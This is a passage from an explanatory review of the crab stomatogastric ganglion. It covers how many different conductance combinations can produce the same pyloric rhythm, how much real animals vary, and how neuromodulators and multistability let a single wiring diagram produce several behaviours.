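3. They train a network that takes a list of features and returns a probability distribution over parameters, $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable weights.
4. They enter the features of a real recording and read off the distribution.

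In the basic version, which they used for the pyloric circuit, training consists of adjusting the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_j \log q_\phi(\theta_j \mid x_j)$$

This sum is small when the network assigns a high probability to the parameters that produced each simulation. If very different parameter settings produce nearly the same features, the sum is smallest when the network spreads its probability over all of them, since any of them might have been the source. The method can therefore recover a whole set of solutions rather than a single best fit. On simpler problems where the correct posterior was known by other means, the network's estimate agreed closely with it.

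Gonçalves and colleagues described one crab's pyloric rhythm using the 15 features from the lobster study and three more that excluded unrealistic voltage plateaus. The posterior was broad for many of the 31 conductances, meaning that a wide range of values was compatible with the rhythm. The rhythm was recorded only at 11 °C, from a ganglion with its modulatory inputs cut, so some of these values might fail at higher temperatures.

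To test whether distant solutions are connected, they picked two settings that had very different conductances but both closely reproduced the recorded rhythm, and searched for a continuous route between them along which the posterior stayed high. They found a winding route, and the rhythm hardly changed along it. But a step 1/27 as long as the route, taken at a right angle to it in the direction in which the posterior fell fastest, destroyed the rhythm. The solution set near this route is therefore long in some directions, which modellers call sloppy, and very thin in others, which they call stiff.

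One route between two settings does not prove that all the solutions form a single region. Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to rule out isolated "islands" of working settings that the network has missed. Fournier and colleagues saw their 100 models form clusters when they used t-SNE to plot the conductances in two dimensions, but t-SNE does not preserve long distances, so the gaps between clusters may not exist in the solution set. Fournier and colleagues found their models with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates over many generations. When Gonçalves and colleagues tried a different genetic algorithm on a model of one neuron, the best settings it found matched the data as well as theirs did but came from small parts of the posterior. Fournier and colleagues ran 100 separate searches, which should help, but their models may still cover less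 than the full range of solutions.

When Gonçalves and colleagues matched only the number of spikes in the same one-neuron model, which had eight parameters, they found settings that produced the right number at the wrong times. Matching more features of the voltage, up to seven in all, narrowed the posterior, but even then it constrained some parameters much more than others. The potassium conductance was fairly well determined, but the time constant of the cell's adaptation (the slowing of its firing during a long stimulus) was not.

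### Which conductances compensate

A broad posterior could mean that a conductance barely affects the rhythm, or that it matters a great deal but other conductances can compensate for it. Gonçalves and colleagues tested this by choosing each of the 31 values independently from its own posterior range. The resulting circuits were rarely pyloric, even though each value occurs in working circuits, so the conductances have to be matched to one another.

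The posterior showed little sign of this at first, because almost every pair of conductances was only weakly correlated across the solutions. These correlations were weak because the other 29 conductances also vary. Suppose that three positive parameters, $x$, $y$ and $z$, must multiply to 8. Then $x$ and $y$ can take almost any pair of values, because $z$ can change to keep the product at 8. But if $z$ is fixed at 2, $x$ and $y$ must multiply to 4, so a higher $x$ requires a lower $y$.

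Gonçalves and colleagues did the equivalent for the circuit by holding 29 conductances at their values in one working setting and mapping which values of the remaining two kept the rhythm. Typically only a narrow band of combinations did. They repeated this for 500 settings and averaged the correlations, which were now much stronger. The strongest were mostly between conductances in the same cell, while those between different cells were mainly weak. The correlations also tended to persist across settings, so a pair of conductances can often compensate for each other in a similar way whatever the rest of the circuit is like.

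In all three cells, the transient potassium current and the hyperpolarization-activated current rose and fell together. This makes sense because the potassium current delays a cell's rebound from inhibition and the hyperpolarization-activated current speeds it up, so a cell with more of both can still fire on time. It also agrees with an experiment in which researchers made PD and LP neurons produce extra channels for the potassium current, and the hyperpolarization-activated current increased too. The model also predicts that a cell can offset a change in the inhibition it receives by adjusting its hyperpolarization-activated current. Dynamic-clamp experiments on LP and PD neurons have found that various combinations of inhibition and this current produce similar activity. The agreement is only qualitative, and a model can show which trade-offs would preserve the rhythm but not which ones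 crabs use.

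## How much real animals differ under the same behaviour

A solution set doesn't show which of its working circuits real animals have. A crab's genes, growth and past activity set its conductances, and they might restrict the whole species to a small part of the set. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wrote only that their simulations suggested there "could be considerable animal-to-animal variability".

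### The case for tight regulation

In *Models wagging the dog* (2007), Nowotny, Szűcs and colleagues challenged the stronger claim that animals really do build their circuits with widely varying parameters, which they took to be the main conclusion of the 2004 study. They questioned whether databases of models are suited to such a question at all and, drawing on their own experiments and models, concluded that the matter was still open. A statement accompanying the article in the University of Sussex's repository is blunter. It describes the work as refuting the claim that anyone has shown that completely different configurations can produce the behaviour seen in experiments, and warns of a "dangerous misunderstanding" in the field. Even this statement denies only that the proof exists and doesn't imply that animals are all alike.

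A year earlier, two of the four authors, Szűcs and Selverston, had published an experimental argument for uniformity in *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network*. They reasoned that if animals balance one current against another, removing one should expose the differences between animals. Suppose the delay before a PD burst depends on the transient potassium current minus the hyperpolarization-activated current. A lobster with 6 units of the first and 2 of the second has the same delay as one with 9 and 5, because in both cases the result is 4. If a drug blocks the potassium current in both, the results become −2 and −5, and the delays should no longer match.

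They tried this on spiny lobsters, using one drug that blocks the transient potassium current and two that each block one class of synapse. Blocking the potassium current sped up the rhythm by an average of 52.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10.8 (12 animals). It also changed the PD neurons' bursts, in which the spikes normally come faster towards the end. The bursts now started abruptly and slowed down, much as LP's do. Blocking the glutamate synapses shortened the timing of LP relative to PD by 25 ± 13 per cent, and blocking the acetylcholine synapses lengthened it by 48 ± 24 per cent (11 animals each). None of the drugs significantly increased the spread between animals, and Szűcs and Selverston concluded that the circuit's neurons probably do not differ several-fold from animal to animal.

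They also objected that modellers usually judge a model by its gross pattern of bursts, as in the 2004 search. The shape of a burst and the timing of the spikes inside it depend more closely on a cell's own currents, and are also similar from lobster to lobster. A model could therefore match the period and phases of the bursts but still get the spikes wrong.

The reasoning behind the drug test holds when two currents do balance each other. In 2003, Jason MacLean and colleagues gave lobster STG neurons extra transient potassium channels. The hyperpolarization-activated current rose to match, which left the firing almost unchanged. The effect of the extra channels appeared only when the researchers blocked the hyperpolarization-activated current.

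The test is not very sensitive, though. If we treat the measurements before and after the drug as separate samples, the standard deviation across 12 animals would have to rise by a factor of about 1.9 for the change to be significant at the 5 per cent level in an ordinary comparison of variances. With six animals, the smallest group of LP neurons in the study, the factor would be about 2.7. The responses also look less uniform when we consider their size. In the acetylcholine experiment, a lobster one standard deviation below the average shifted by 24 per cent, and a lobster one standard deviation above it shifted by 72 per cent.

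Blocking a current also reveals only the differences that the current was offsetting. If two lobsters have the same amount of transient potassium current but differ in two other currents in ways that cancel out, both may respond to the drug in the same way. When modellers simulated this drug and the neuromodulator dopamine in model pyloric circuits, the circuits that responded correctly still differed widely in some parameters. So the lobster experiment is evidence against large, random mismatches around one important current, but it does not show that every conductance is the same in every animal.

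### What voltage clamps and gene counts show

A more direct approach is to measure the conductances with a voltage clamp, which holds a cell at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues used this method in 1999 on the inferior cardiac neuron, another cell in the crab's STG. According to Szűcs and Selverston, the densities of three potassium currents in that study varied two- to fivefold between animals.

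Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006), in *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons*, tested the common assumption that all neurons of one type have the same intrinsic properties. They measured membrane currents in identified crab neurons and counted the messenger RNA for several channels. Messenger RNA is the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein, so the count indicates how much of a channel the cell is set up to produce, but not how many working channels reach the membrane. In LP neurons, three potassium currents varied two- to fourfold between crabs, and so did the messenger RNA for their channels.

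Szűcs and Selverston accepted that variation of this size might be real, but objected that it was far smaller than in the models, where a current could differ eightfold, or be present in one cell and absent in another. They also cited several studies of pyloric neurons in which the standard deviation of a current was less than 0.3 times the mean, and called this variation relatively small. Some of the disagreement is about which statistic to quote, because a standard deviation and a fold range can describe the same data. If a conductance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 times the mean, about 95 per cent of animals lie between 0.4 and 1.6 times the mean, which is a fourfold range.

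Later counts of messenger RNA varied eightfold or more for some genes, though not in the pyloric circuit. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, measured messenger RNA from eight channel genes in the large motor neurons that drive the crab's heart and found three- to ninefold ranges.

Some of this spread must be measurement error. Szűcs and Selverston point out that an electrode in the cell body may fail to control the voltage in distant branches, that drugs may not isolate a current completely, and that a cell's capacitance, which researchers use to correct for its size, is a poor guide to its surface area. A conductance can also depend on the cell's recent activity, as the potassium and hyperpolarization-activated conductances did in lobster LP neurons. Some of the differences measured between animals might therefore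 be temporary.

Each crab has a matched pair of PD neurons, so variation within a crab can be compared with variation between crabs. In their review of electrically coupled circuits, Otopalik and colleagues show that messenger RNA for the gene behind the hyperpolarization-activated current varies three- to fourfold across animals, while the two PD neurons of any one crab have closely similar amounts. Random error in measuring single cells is therefore unlikely to explain most of the variation, since it would make the two cells of one crab differ about as much as cells from different crabs. The variation could still reflect recent differences in activity between animals, because the two cells in each crab burst together and share the same history.

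### The rhythm and its parameters in the same crabs

Measuring conductances in some crabs and rhythms in others can't show whether a crab with an unusual conductance also has an unusual rhythm. *Beyond Optimality to Understanding Neuronal Circuits*, the abstract of a talk on the STG, therefore recommends measuring as many parameters as possible in each individual. In an experiment of this kind published in 2009, Marder's laboratory recorded about two minutes of the pyloric rhythm in each of 69 crabs, and in smaller groups it also measured some of the currents and synapses that shape LP's bursts.

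| Quantity | Crabs | Mean | Standard deviation (% of mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the rhythm | 69 | 0.90 s | 18.8 |
| Synaptic conductance from AB to LP | 22 | 97 nS | 32.5 |
| Synaptic conductance from PD to LP | 22 | 57 nS | 40.5 |
| Both synaptic inputs together | 22 | 154 nS | 18.9 |
| Peptide-activated current in LP | 15 | 3.19 nA | 38.6 |

The period of the rhythm ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds across crabs, although each crab kept its own period to within about 1.5 per cent from cycle to cycle. The phases differed much less between crabs. The most variable phase, the start of PY's burst, had a standard deviation of 0.05 of a cycle.

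Some of the differences in parameters correlated with differences in the output. Crabs with a stronger synapse from PD to LP tended to start their LP burst later in the cycle (a correlation of 0.77). LP also tended to start later in crabs with more of the peptide-activated current (a correlation of 0.75), even though this current excites LP and should make it fire earlier. Part of the explanation may be that these crabs also tended to have a stronger PD synapse, which delays LP. A researcher who had measured only the current might have wrongly concluded that it delays LP.

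These correlations are the best answer to the worry about measurement error. Random error in measuring a synapse would weaken its correlation with LP's timing, which the laboratory measured separately, and would not create one. They also show that the synapse's variation is not fully hidden behind an identical rhythm. A correlation of 0.77 means that LP's phase accounts for about 59 per cent of the variance in the strength of the PD synapse. If we knew the phase, our uncertainty about that synapse would fall from a standard deviation of 23 nS to

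$$23 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.77^2} \approx 15 \text{ nS}$$

on a mean of 57. The rhythm narrows the possibilities for this synapse without coming close to fixing its value.

### Shape varies too, and may not matter

Neurons of one type also differ in how they branch. Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, filled one gastric mill neuron with dye in each of 14 crabs and traced its branches. These neurons take part in the STG's slower rhythm. Total branch length and the number of branch points each had a standard deviation of about 40 per cent of the mean.

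To test how this affects the cell's signals, they released glutamate with a flash of light at 7 to 20 spots on each of ten neurons, between 100 and 800 micrometres from the cell body, and recorded the response at the cell body. Current injected at the cell body sets the voltage there but may have less effect at the tip of a long branch, which would make the reversal potential of the glutamate response appear to shift with distance. The reversal potential hardly shifted, and its standard deviation within a cell averaged 4 per cent of the mean. This suggests that slow signals cross these cells with little loss, whatever route they take.

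Variation in branch length differs from variation in two currents that balance each other, because nothing has to compensate for a long branch if its length barely affects the signal. Both kinds can produce a wide range, so a wide range alone is weak evidence that an animal makes its rhythm in a different way. The result also weakens Szűcs and Selverston's suggestion that differences in cell shape, together with the location of channels, account for much of the natural variation in bursting. But Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues tested only the passive spread of signals, in a cell outside the pyloric circuit.

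### Parameters that vary together

In the table, LP's combined input from AB and PD varies less than either part does. The two parts had a correlation of −0.46, so a crab with a strong synapse from one tended to have a weak synapse from the other. The standard deviation of a sum depends on this correlation, $r$:

$$\sigma_{AB+PD} = \sqrt{\sigma_{AB}^2 + \sigma_{PD}^2 + 2r\,\sigma_{AB}\,\sigma_{PD}}$$

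If synapses with standard deviations of 32 and 23 nS varied independently, their total would have a standard deviation of 39 nS. A correlation of −0.46 reduces this to about 30 nS, close to the 29 nS that the laboratory measured. Individual parameters can therefore vary widely while their total, which is what matters to the next cell, varies much less.

The method could produce part of the correlation. The laboratory separated the two inputs by their reversal potentials, about −70 mV for AB's synapse and −90 mV for PD's. An error of 1 mV in the combined reversal potential would shift about 8 nS of estimated conductance from one input to the other, making them appear to compensate for each other.

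Cell size could produce correlations of the opposite sign. If a cell has twice the capacitance and twice every conductance, both sides of the voltage equation double and the voltage behaves as before. Large cells would then have more of every channel, and every pair of conductances would rise together without the cell adjusting anything. But the correlations are more selective. Tobin and colleagues found them in many pairs of channels, and Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2007), in *Quantitative expression profiling of identified neurons reveals cell-specific constraints*, had earlier found that the constraints on channel expression in the STG depend on the type of cell. Size alone would not explain why two channels are correlated in one type of neuron but not in another.

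Activity-dependent regulation might explain it. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so the concentration of calcium inside gives the cell a running measure of its own activity. Suppose that a cell makes more of two channel types when its calcium, $c$, is below a target $c^*$, and less when it is above:

$$\tau_1\frac{dg_1}{dt} = c^* - c, \qquad \tau_2\frac{dg_2}{dt} = c^* - c$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two maximal conductances, and the time constants $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set how slowly each one responds. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

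$$\frac{dg_1}{dg_2} = \frac{\tau_2}{\tau_1}$$

so the two conductances always change in a fixed proportion. If $\tau_2$ is three times $\tau_1$ and both conductances start near zero, the cell moves along the line $g_1 = 3g_2$ until its calcium reaches the target. One cell might stop at 30 and 10 units. Another cell, which needs more current to overcome a leaky membrane, might stop at 60 and 20. Both have the same average calcium and the same ratio of conductances, but each conductance differs twofold between them. Cells that started from other values would end up on parallel lines, which would add scatter.

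Under such a rule, a cell can control its activity tightly without controlling any single conductance tightly, so a consistent rhythm is poor evidence that each conductance is consistent. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes theoretical and experimental work indicating that neurons adjust their channels and synapses to maintain a target level of excitation. This can't be the only mechanism, because when MacLean and colleagues gave lobster neurons a mutant potassium channel that passes no current, the hyperpolarization-activated current still rose. The cells were apparently responding to the channel's gene product, not to a change in their firing.

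These findings answer part of Nowotny and colleagues' objection. Conductances and synapses in the same type of neuron do vary several-fold between animals, and error does not account for the variation. But the 2009 experiment measured only a handful of parameters in any one crab, while the 2004 model has 31. It therefore could not show that two crabs with the same rhythm have circuits as different as the extremes in the database, where a synapse can be missing from one circuit and very strong in another. The correlations suggest that real crabs occupy a thinner region of parameter space than the models do. A researcher who knew the species' usual ranges and correlations could use them to rule out many of the model's solutions before recording any bursts.

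### Sea slugs and leeches

Circuits can differ more between related species than between individuals of the same species. In 2017, Akira Sakurai and Paul Katz compared two sea slugs, *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris*, which both swim by bending their bodies from side to side. Their swimming circuits contain corresponding neurons, but those neurons are connected differently. Sakurai and Katz stopped the swimming rhythm in *Dendronotus* by blocking synapses with the poison curare. They then used a dynamic clamp to add artificial synapses, arranged as in *Melibe*, and the neurons began to fire alternately again.

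This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of two wiring diagrams, because it shows that neurons from one species can produce the rhythm with connections modelled on the other's. Nobody could have worked out each species' wiring just from how it swims. A connectome would reveal this difference, but it would miss a difference in ion channels between two crabs. Because the two slug species have evolved separately for a long time, the experiment provides little evidence about how much two slugs of the same species can differ.

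The leech's heartbeat supports Szűcs and Selverston in one respect. Four pairs of interneurons inhibit the motor neurons that drive the heart, and the strengths of these synapses help determine when each motor neuron fires. Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, used recordings from six leeches of the interneurons' spikes, the motor neurons' spikes and the strengths of the synapses between them. They fed each leech's recorded interneuron spikes into a model of the motor neurons and searched for parameters that reproduced that leech's output on 18 measures.

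Few models worked when the synapses were fixed at their average measured strengths and only the motor neurons' intrinsic conductances and the electrical coupling between them could vary. Those few failed when given another leech's input. When the synapses could also vary within their measurement error, the search succeeded much more often, and the resulting motor neurons worked well with the other leeches' inputs and synapses. The same intrinsic conductances could therefore serve several animals, but the relative strengths of the synapses had to differ.

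Nobody had measured the intrinsic conductances of these six leeches, so the real cells may vary as much as a crab's do. The researchers did measure the synapses, which varied considerably, but each leech also had its own firing pattern. Since different synapses went with different outputs, this variation is mostly not degeneracy.

Fournier and colleagues found that their pyloric models tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes inside their cells. This does not necessarily conflict with the leech finding, because the pyloric models had to generate a rhythm, whereas the leech models received one from the recordings. The leech's motor neurons only had to fire at the right point in a cycle set by the interneurons, and the inhibition they receive largely determines that point. Günay and colleagues did not test whether the interneurons that generate the heartbeat could also share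 one set of conductances.

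## One wiring diagram, many behaviours

Crabs with different conductances can produce the same rhythm. The stomach circuits of a single crab can also switch between rhythms without changing their wiring. These switches can happen within seconds or minutes, too fast for neurons to grow new connections, and neuromodulators cause many of them.

### What a neuromodulator changes

A fast transmitter opens channels directly, and its effect usually ends within a fraction of a second. A neuromodulator typically binds to a receptor that is not itself a channel. The receptor starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, which can change how many channels are available, the voltage at which they open, or how fast their gates move. Similar reactions at a synapse can change how much transmitter the sending cell releases or how strongly the receiving cell responds. In the STG equations, a modulator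 can therefore change $\bar g_i$, $\bar g_s$, $m_\infty$ or $\tau_m$ without adding or removing cells or synapses.

A shift in the opening voltage can matter as much as new channels. Suppose that a channel has one activation gate, with

$$m_\infty(V) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(V_{1/2} - V)/5}}$$

where $V_{1/2}$ is the voltage in millivolts at which half the channels are open. If $V_{1/2}$ is −40, about 12 per cent of the channels are open at −50 mV. If a modulator moves $V_{1/2}$ to −50, half of them are open at that voltage, and the current is a little over four times as large.

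### One peptide, from membrane to rhythm

Dawn Blitz's laboratory at Miami University has studied how the neuromodulator Gly¹-SIFamide, a short peptide, affects the stomach circuits of the crab *Cancer borealis*. Modulatory commissural neuron 5 (MCN5), which lies outside the STG, sends an axon into the ganglion and releases the peptide there. The peptide's targets include the two lateral posterior gastric (LPG) neurons. Electrical synapses join the LPG neurons to AB and PD, so they normally burst with AB and PD about once a second and, despite their name, take no part in the slower gastric mill rhythm.

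To test how the peptide affects LPG itself, Snyder and Blitz (2022), in *Multiple Intrinsic Membrane Properties are Modulated in a Switch*, isolated the cell from rhythmic input. They blocked the inhibitory glutamate synapses with a drug and silenced the pacemaker by injecting current into the PD neurons. With the peptide, a current of 1 nanoampere changed LPG's voltage by an average of 22.6 mV, compared with 19.2 mV without it (11 cells), so the same input had a larger effect. LPG also fired an average of 26 spikes in the four seconds after a period of artificial inhibition, up from about 2 (8 cells), and its firing slowed less during a long stimulus. With these changes, LPG began to produce long bursts on its own, roughly one every 17 seconds.

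Snyder and Blitz then blocked some of the currents. Without the hyperpolarization-activated current, the gaps between bursts became longer. Without the persistent sodium current, which keeps flowing while the cell stays depolarized, the bursts became shorter. LPG kept bursting even when they blocked both, so the isolated cell needs neither current to burst. But the persistent sodium current was close to essential for LPG's slow bursts when the pyloric rhythm was running. The rhythm continued despite the sodium blocker in five preparations. LPG produced no slow bursts in three of these, and one and eight in 200 seconds in the other two, compared with an average of about 19 without the blocker.

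Bathing the ganglion in the peptide does not quite reproduce the effect of MCN5, because the peptide alone excites LP, which inhibits LPG. MCN5 also releases glutamate, which inhibits LP. In *Neuronal Switching between Single- and Dual-Network Activity*, Fahoum and Blitz (2021) found that 0.3 per cent of LPG's activity occurred at gastric mill frequencies in ordinary saline and about 10 per cent with the peptide. The share rose to 28 per cent when they also silenced LP, close to the 31 per cent they saw when they stimulated MCN5. They also found that LPG's slow bursts need no input from either circuit, while its fast bursts depend on its electrical synapses with the pacemaker.

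In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024) examined how LPG's second role affects the pyloric rhythm. They applied the peptide to 19 isolated ganglia with LP silenced and measured the coefficient of variation of the pyloric period (its standard deviation divided by its mean).

| Condition | Preparations | Coefficient of variation |
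|---|---|---|
| Saline, modulatory nerves intact | 19 | 0.03 |
| Saline, modulatory nerves cut | 12 | 0.08 |
| Peptide | 19 | 0.29 |
| Peptide, IC neuron silenced | 6 | 0.09 |
| Peptide, both LPG neurons killed | 9 | 0.11 |

With the peptide, the cycle period moved between three levels. It was short while LPG produced a slow burst, long while the inferior cardiac (IC) neuron produced one, and intermediate when no gastric mill neuron was bursting.

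Silencing IC removed the long cycles, so IC's bursts evidently slow the pacemaker. But when Gnanabharathi and colleagues killed the LPG neurons by filling them with dye and illuminating them, most of the long cycles disappeared as well as the short ones, even though IC still fired its slow bursts at almost the same rate (12.5 spikes per second, compared with 13.0 before). Most likely, IC inhibits LPG, which passes the effect on to AB and PD through the electrical synapses. The synapse from IC to LPG normally has little effect, but the peptide strengthens it. A connectome could show that this synapse exists in either condition, but not whether it affects the rhythm.

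Gnanabharathi and colleagues could not test the last step directly because they had no way to block only the electrical synapses between LPG and the pacemaker. They also excluded two of the original eleven LPG-killing experiments because the peptide had not shifted the period in both directions in those ganglia to begin with. The same dose therefore does not produce the full effect in every crab, even though the wiring is the same.

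### Neurons that change circuits, and circuits that merge

Researchers had known about cases like LPG for decades. James Weimann and Eve Marder studied crab neurons that can fire with the pyloric rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm or both. They argued in 1994 that these neurons are integral members of more than one circuit and so help shape the rhythms they join. If they are right, "pyloric" and "gastric" partly describe what a neuron is doing at the time, and one can't always divide the wiring diagram into two fixed circuits.

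Whole circuits can also merge. In 1990, Patsy Dickinson and colleagues applied a different peptide, red pigment concentrating hormone, to the stomatogastric system of the spiny lobster. The circuits for the gastric mill and the cardiac sac, another region of the foregut, stopped producing separate rhythms and produced a joint one that differed from both. The peptide had greatly strengthened the synapses from one circuit to the other. A year later, Pierre Meyrand, John Simmers and Maurice Moulins reported that modulatory neurons in the European lobster can temporarily combine neurons from three circuits into a new one, which the team linked to swallowing.

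It is less clear how far this extends to vertebrates. According to *Contributions of h- and Na+/K+ Pump Currents to the Generation*, researchers have only partly resolved whether the spinal cord uses a dedicated circuit for each rhythm or modulates a single circuit to produce several. Turtles use some of the same spinal interneurons for scratching and swimming, and others for only one of the two. A connectome would be more informative if the circuits were dedicated, because a researcher could at least see that they were separate.

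### Several routes to the same switch

The peptide that recruits LPG changes the cell's own channels, while the one that merges the lobster's circuits acts largely through synapses. *Multiple Mechanisms Switch an Electrically Coupled, Synaptically Inhibited Neuron* (Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder, 2013) uses a five-neuron model to study how a neuron can move from one rhythm to another. One pair of mutually inhibiting neurons produces a fast rhythm, like the pyloric rhythm, and a second such pair produces a slow one, like the gastric mill rhythm. The fifth neuron, the hub, has electrical synapses with both pairs and receives inhibition from both. It represents IC, according to *The Art of Grid Fields*.

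The electrical synapses pull the hub's voltage towards that of its neighbours, and the inhibition limits when it can fire. Gutierrez and colleagues varied the strengths of both and found that several different changes could switch the hub between the fast and slow rhythms. So if adding a drug moved IC from pyloric to gastric mill timing, the switch alone would not show whether the drug had altered the electrical coupling or the inhibition. Prinz and colleagues found degeneracy in a steady rhythm, and this result shows it in a change of rhythm too.

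Bittner, Palmigiano and colleagues (2021), in *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference*, examined the same model with only two unknowns, the strength of the electrical synapses and the strength of the inhibition onto the hub. They trained a neural network to find combinations at which the hub fired about 0.55 times a second, between the rates of the two pairs (roughly 0.35 and 0.68). A range of combinations worked. As in the pyloric model, changing the parameters in one direction had little effect on the behaviour, while changing them in another had a large effect. Even with the full wiring diagram and all but two parameters known, the hub's frequency did not determine either strength.

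### From gallop to trot

Switching is harder to control when the neurons differ, because the same modulator can affect each one differently. Fyon and colleagues built a simulated circuit to deal with this problem. It has four motor neurons, one for each leg, and four controlling neurons, two for the gallop and two for the trot. The two neurons for each gait inhibit each other. During a gallop, the gallop neurons burst while the trot neurons fire steadily. The bursts of inhibition make the two front legs move together and alternate with the hind legs. The circuit switches to a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, when the gallop neurons start firing steadily and the trot neurons start bursting.

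The connections from the controlling neurons to the motor neurons already contain both gaits, so modulation only selects between them. The wiring also limits what modulation can achieve. When Fyon and colleagues used a single controlling neuron for each gait, the legs did not settle into a regular pattern in any of 20 simulations with different starting voltages. They also give a proof that this simpler circuit cannot gallop, but the simulations are better evidence because one step of the proof appears to hold only if a single number describes each neuron's state, and their model neurons need many.

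The neurons have seven types of ion channel. Fyon and colleagues summarise the maximal conductances $\bar g$ of each neuron as three feedback gains, which describe how the cell's currents respond to a change in voltage on fast, slow and very slow timescales:

$$\begin{pmatrix} g_f \\ g_s \\ g_u \end{pmatrix} = S(V_{th})\,\bar g$$

Here $S$ is a table of sensitivities at the cell's threshold voltage $V_{th}$. The three gains largely determine whether a neuron bursts or fires steadily. Because there are seven conductances and only three gains, many combinations of conductances give the same gains. The controller has target gains for bursting and for steady firing, and it adjusts some of each neuron's conductances until the neuron reaches the target.

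A simplified case shows why the adjustment has to depend on the neuron. Suppose that there is a single gain, equal to conductance $x$ minus conductance $y$, and that a neuron bursts if its gain is at least 4. One neuron has $x = 6$ and $y = 4$, and another has $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, so both have a gain of 2 and fire steadily. A modulator that raises $x$ by half gives

$$9 - 4 = 5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4.5 - 1 = 3.5$$

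and only the first neuron starts to burst. To bring both to a gain of 5, a controller would have to raise $x$ by 50 per cent in the first and by 100 per cent in the second. Adding 3 units to each would also work here, but only because the neurons started with equal gains and $x$ has the same effect in both.

With the two-neuron arrangement, the controller switched all 200 simulated networks from gallop to trot, although their conductances varied up to fivefold. This spread is similar to that measured for some potassium currents in crabs, though Fyon and colleagues describe it as far beyond biological limits. They rely on earlier work for the claim that a fixed rule would fail, and did not test such a rule on the 200 networks. Their simulations show that a controller that responds to each neuron's state is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. In the LPG experiments, every ganglion received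 the same concentration of peptide, and most responded similarly. A cruder signal may be enough in crabs because their conductances vary together, which leaves fewer combinations to handle, but nobody has tested this explanation for LPG.

### Why one diagram can have several outputs

Neuromodulation is only one reason why the same wiring can produce different outputs. A circuit can also have several stable patterns without any change in its parameters, or the diagram may simply leave out parameters that affect the output. One equation can illustrate all of these. Suppose that the output $x$ of a circuit follows

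$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a + x - x^3$$

where $a$ is a property of the cells that the wiring diagram does not show. If $a$ is 0.5, $x$ always settles at about 1.19, and if $a$ is −0.5, it always settles at about −1.19. A modulator that changes $a$ from one to the other therefore changes the output. But if $a$ is 0, $x$ can settle at either 1 or −1, depending on where it starts, and a brief push past zero can move it permanently from one to the other. A researcher who has the diagram but has not measured $a$ will not know which output to expect, even if the animal's own $a$ never changes.

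Bem, Meyrand and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Stability and Pattern-Selection in Oscillatory Networks with Fast Inhibition and Electrical Synapses*, simulated networks of two, four and six cells with several stable firing patterns. With the same connections and parameters, the cells could fire either together or in alternation. A brief signal arriving at the right time in the cycle could switch a network from one pattern to the other. Predicting such a network's output therefore requires knowing its current state or recent input, however accurately its parameters are measured.

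After a circuit switches, it can be hard to tell whether a modulator or a brief signal caused the change. If $x$ is at −1 and a modulator raises $a$ from 0 to 0.5, $x$ moves to 1.19. When the modulator washes out and $a$ returns to 0, $x$ settles at 1 instead of returning to −1. Someone who measured the circuit only before and after would find the same parameters but a different output, and might wrongly conclude that no parameter had ever changed.

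Missing parameters can matter even without a neuromodulator. In Prinz and colleagues' search, circuits with identical synapses did not all produce the rhythm. A map that showed the seven synapses of the pyloric model but not whether each was excitatory or inhibitory would be compatible with $2^7 = 128$ circuits, even ignoring synaptic strengths. A map that marked the electrical synapse between the pacemaker and LPG would not show that current passes more easily from the pacemaker to LPG than in the other direction. Gutierrez and Marder (2013), in *Rectifying Electrical Synapses Can Affect the Influence of Synaptic Modulation*, used model circuits to show that such a directional preference can alter how much a change in synaptic strength affects the rhythm.

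Some of the parameters missing from a wiring diagram also change as the circuit runs. Marder, Abbott and colleagues point out in *Memory from the dynamics of intrinsic membrane currents* (1996) that activity can modify a neuron's membrane properties as well as its synapses. Two copies of a circuit with the same wiring and the same initial conductances could therefore respond differently if one had been more active.

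### What a connectome leaves out

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) that a wiring diagram is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. If a circuit can produce two rhythms with the same wiring, no one can predict from the wiring alone which one it will produce. The diagram can still show which rhythms are possible, or that some are much more likely than others. It also explains how IC can slow the pacemaker through LPG, which a list of channels could not.

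The hermaphrodite of the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. On food, a worm alternates between roaming, in which it moves quickly over a wide area, and dwelling, in which it stays in a small one. Each state can last for minutes. Steven Flavell, Bargmann and colleagues found in 2013 that serotonin prolongs dwelling and that a peptide called PDF prolongs roaming. The diagram includes the neurons that release these chemicals, but no one could tell from the diagram alone which state a worm was in.

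Worms also differ in social behaviour, with some wild strains gathering in clumps on food and others feeding alone. Mario de Bono and Bargmann traced this difference in 1998 to a single amino acid in a neuropeptide receptor, NPR-1. Later work found that the receptor acts partly in a neuron called RMG, which has electrical synapses with several sensory neurons. The diagram shows RMG and these synapses, but not which version of the receptor a worm has. Roaming and dwelling are the better example, though, because a single worm switches between them every few minutes without rewiring, whereas two strains might also have small differences in wiring.

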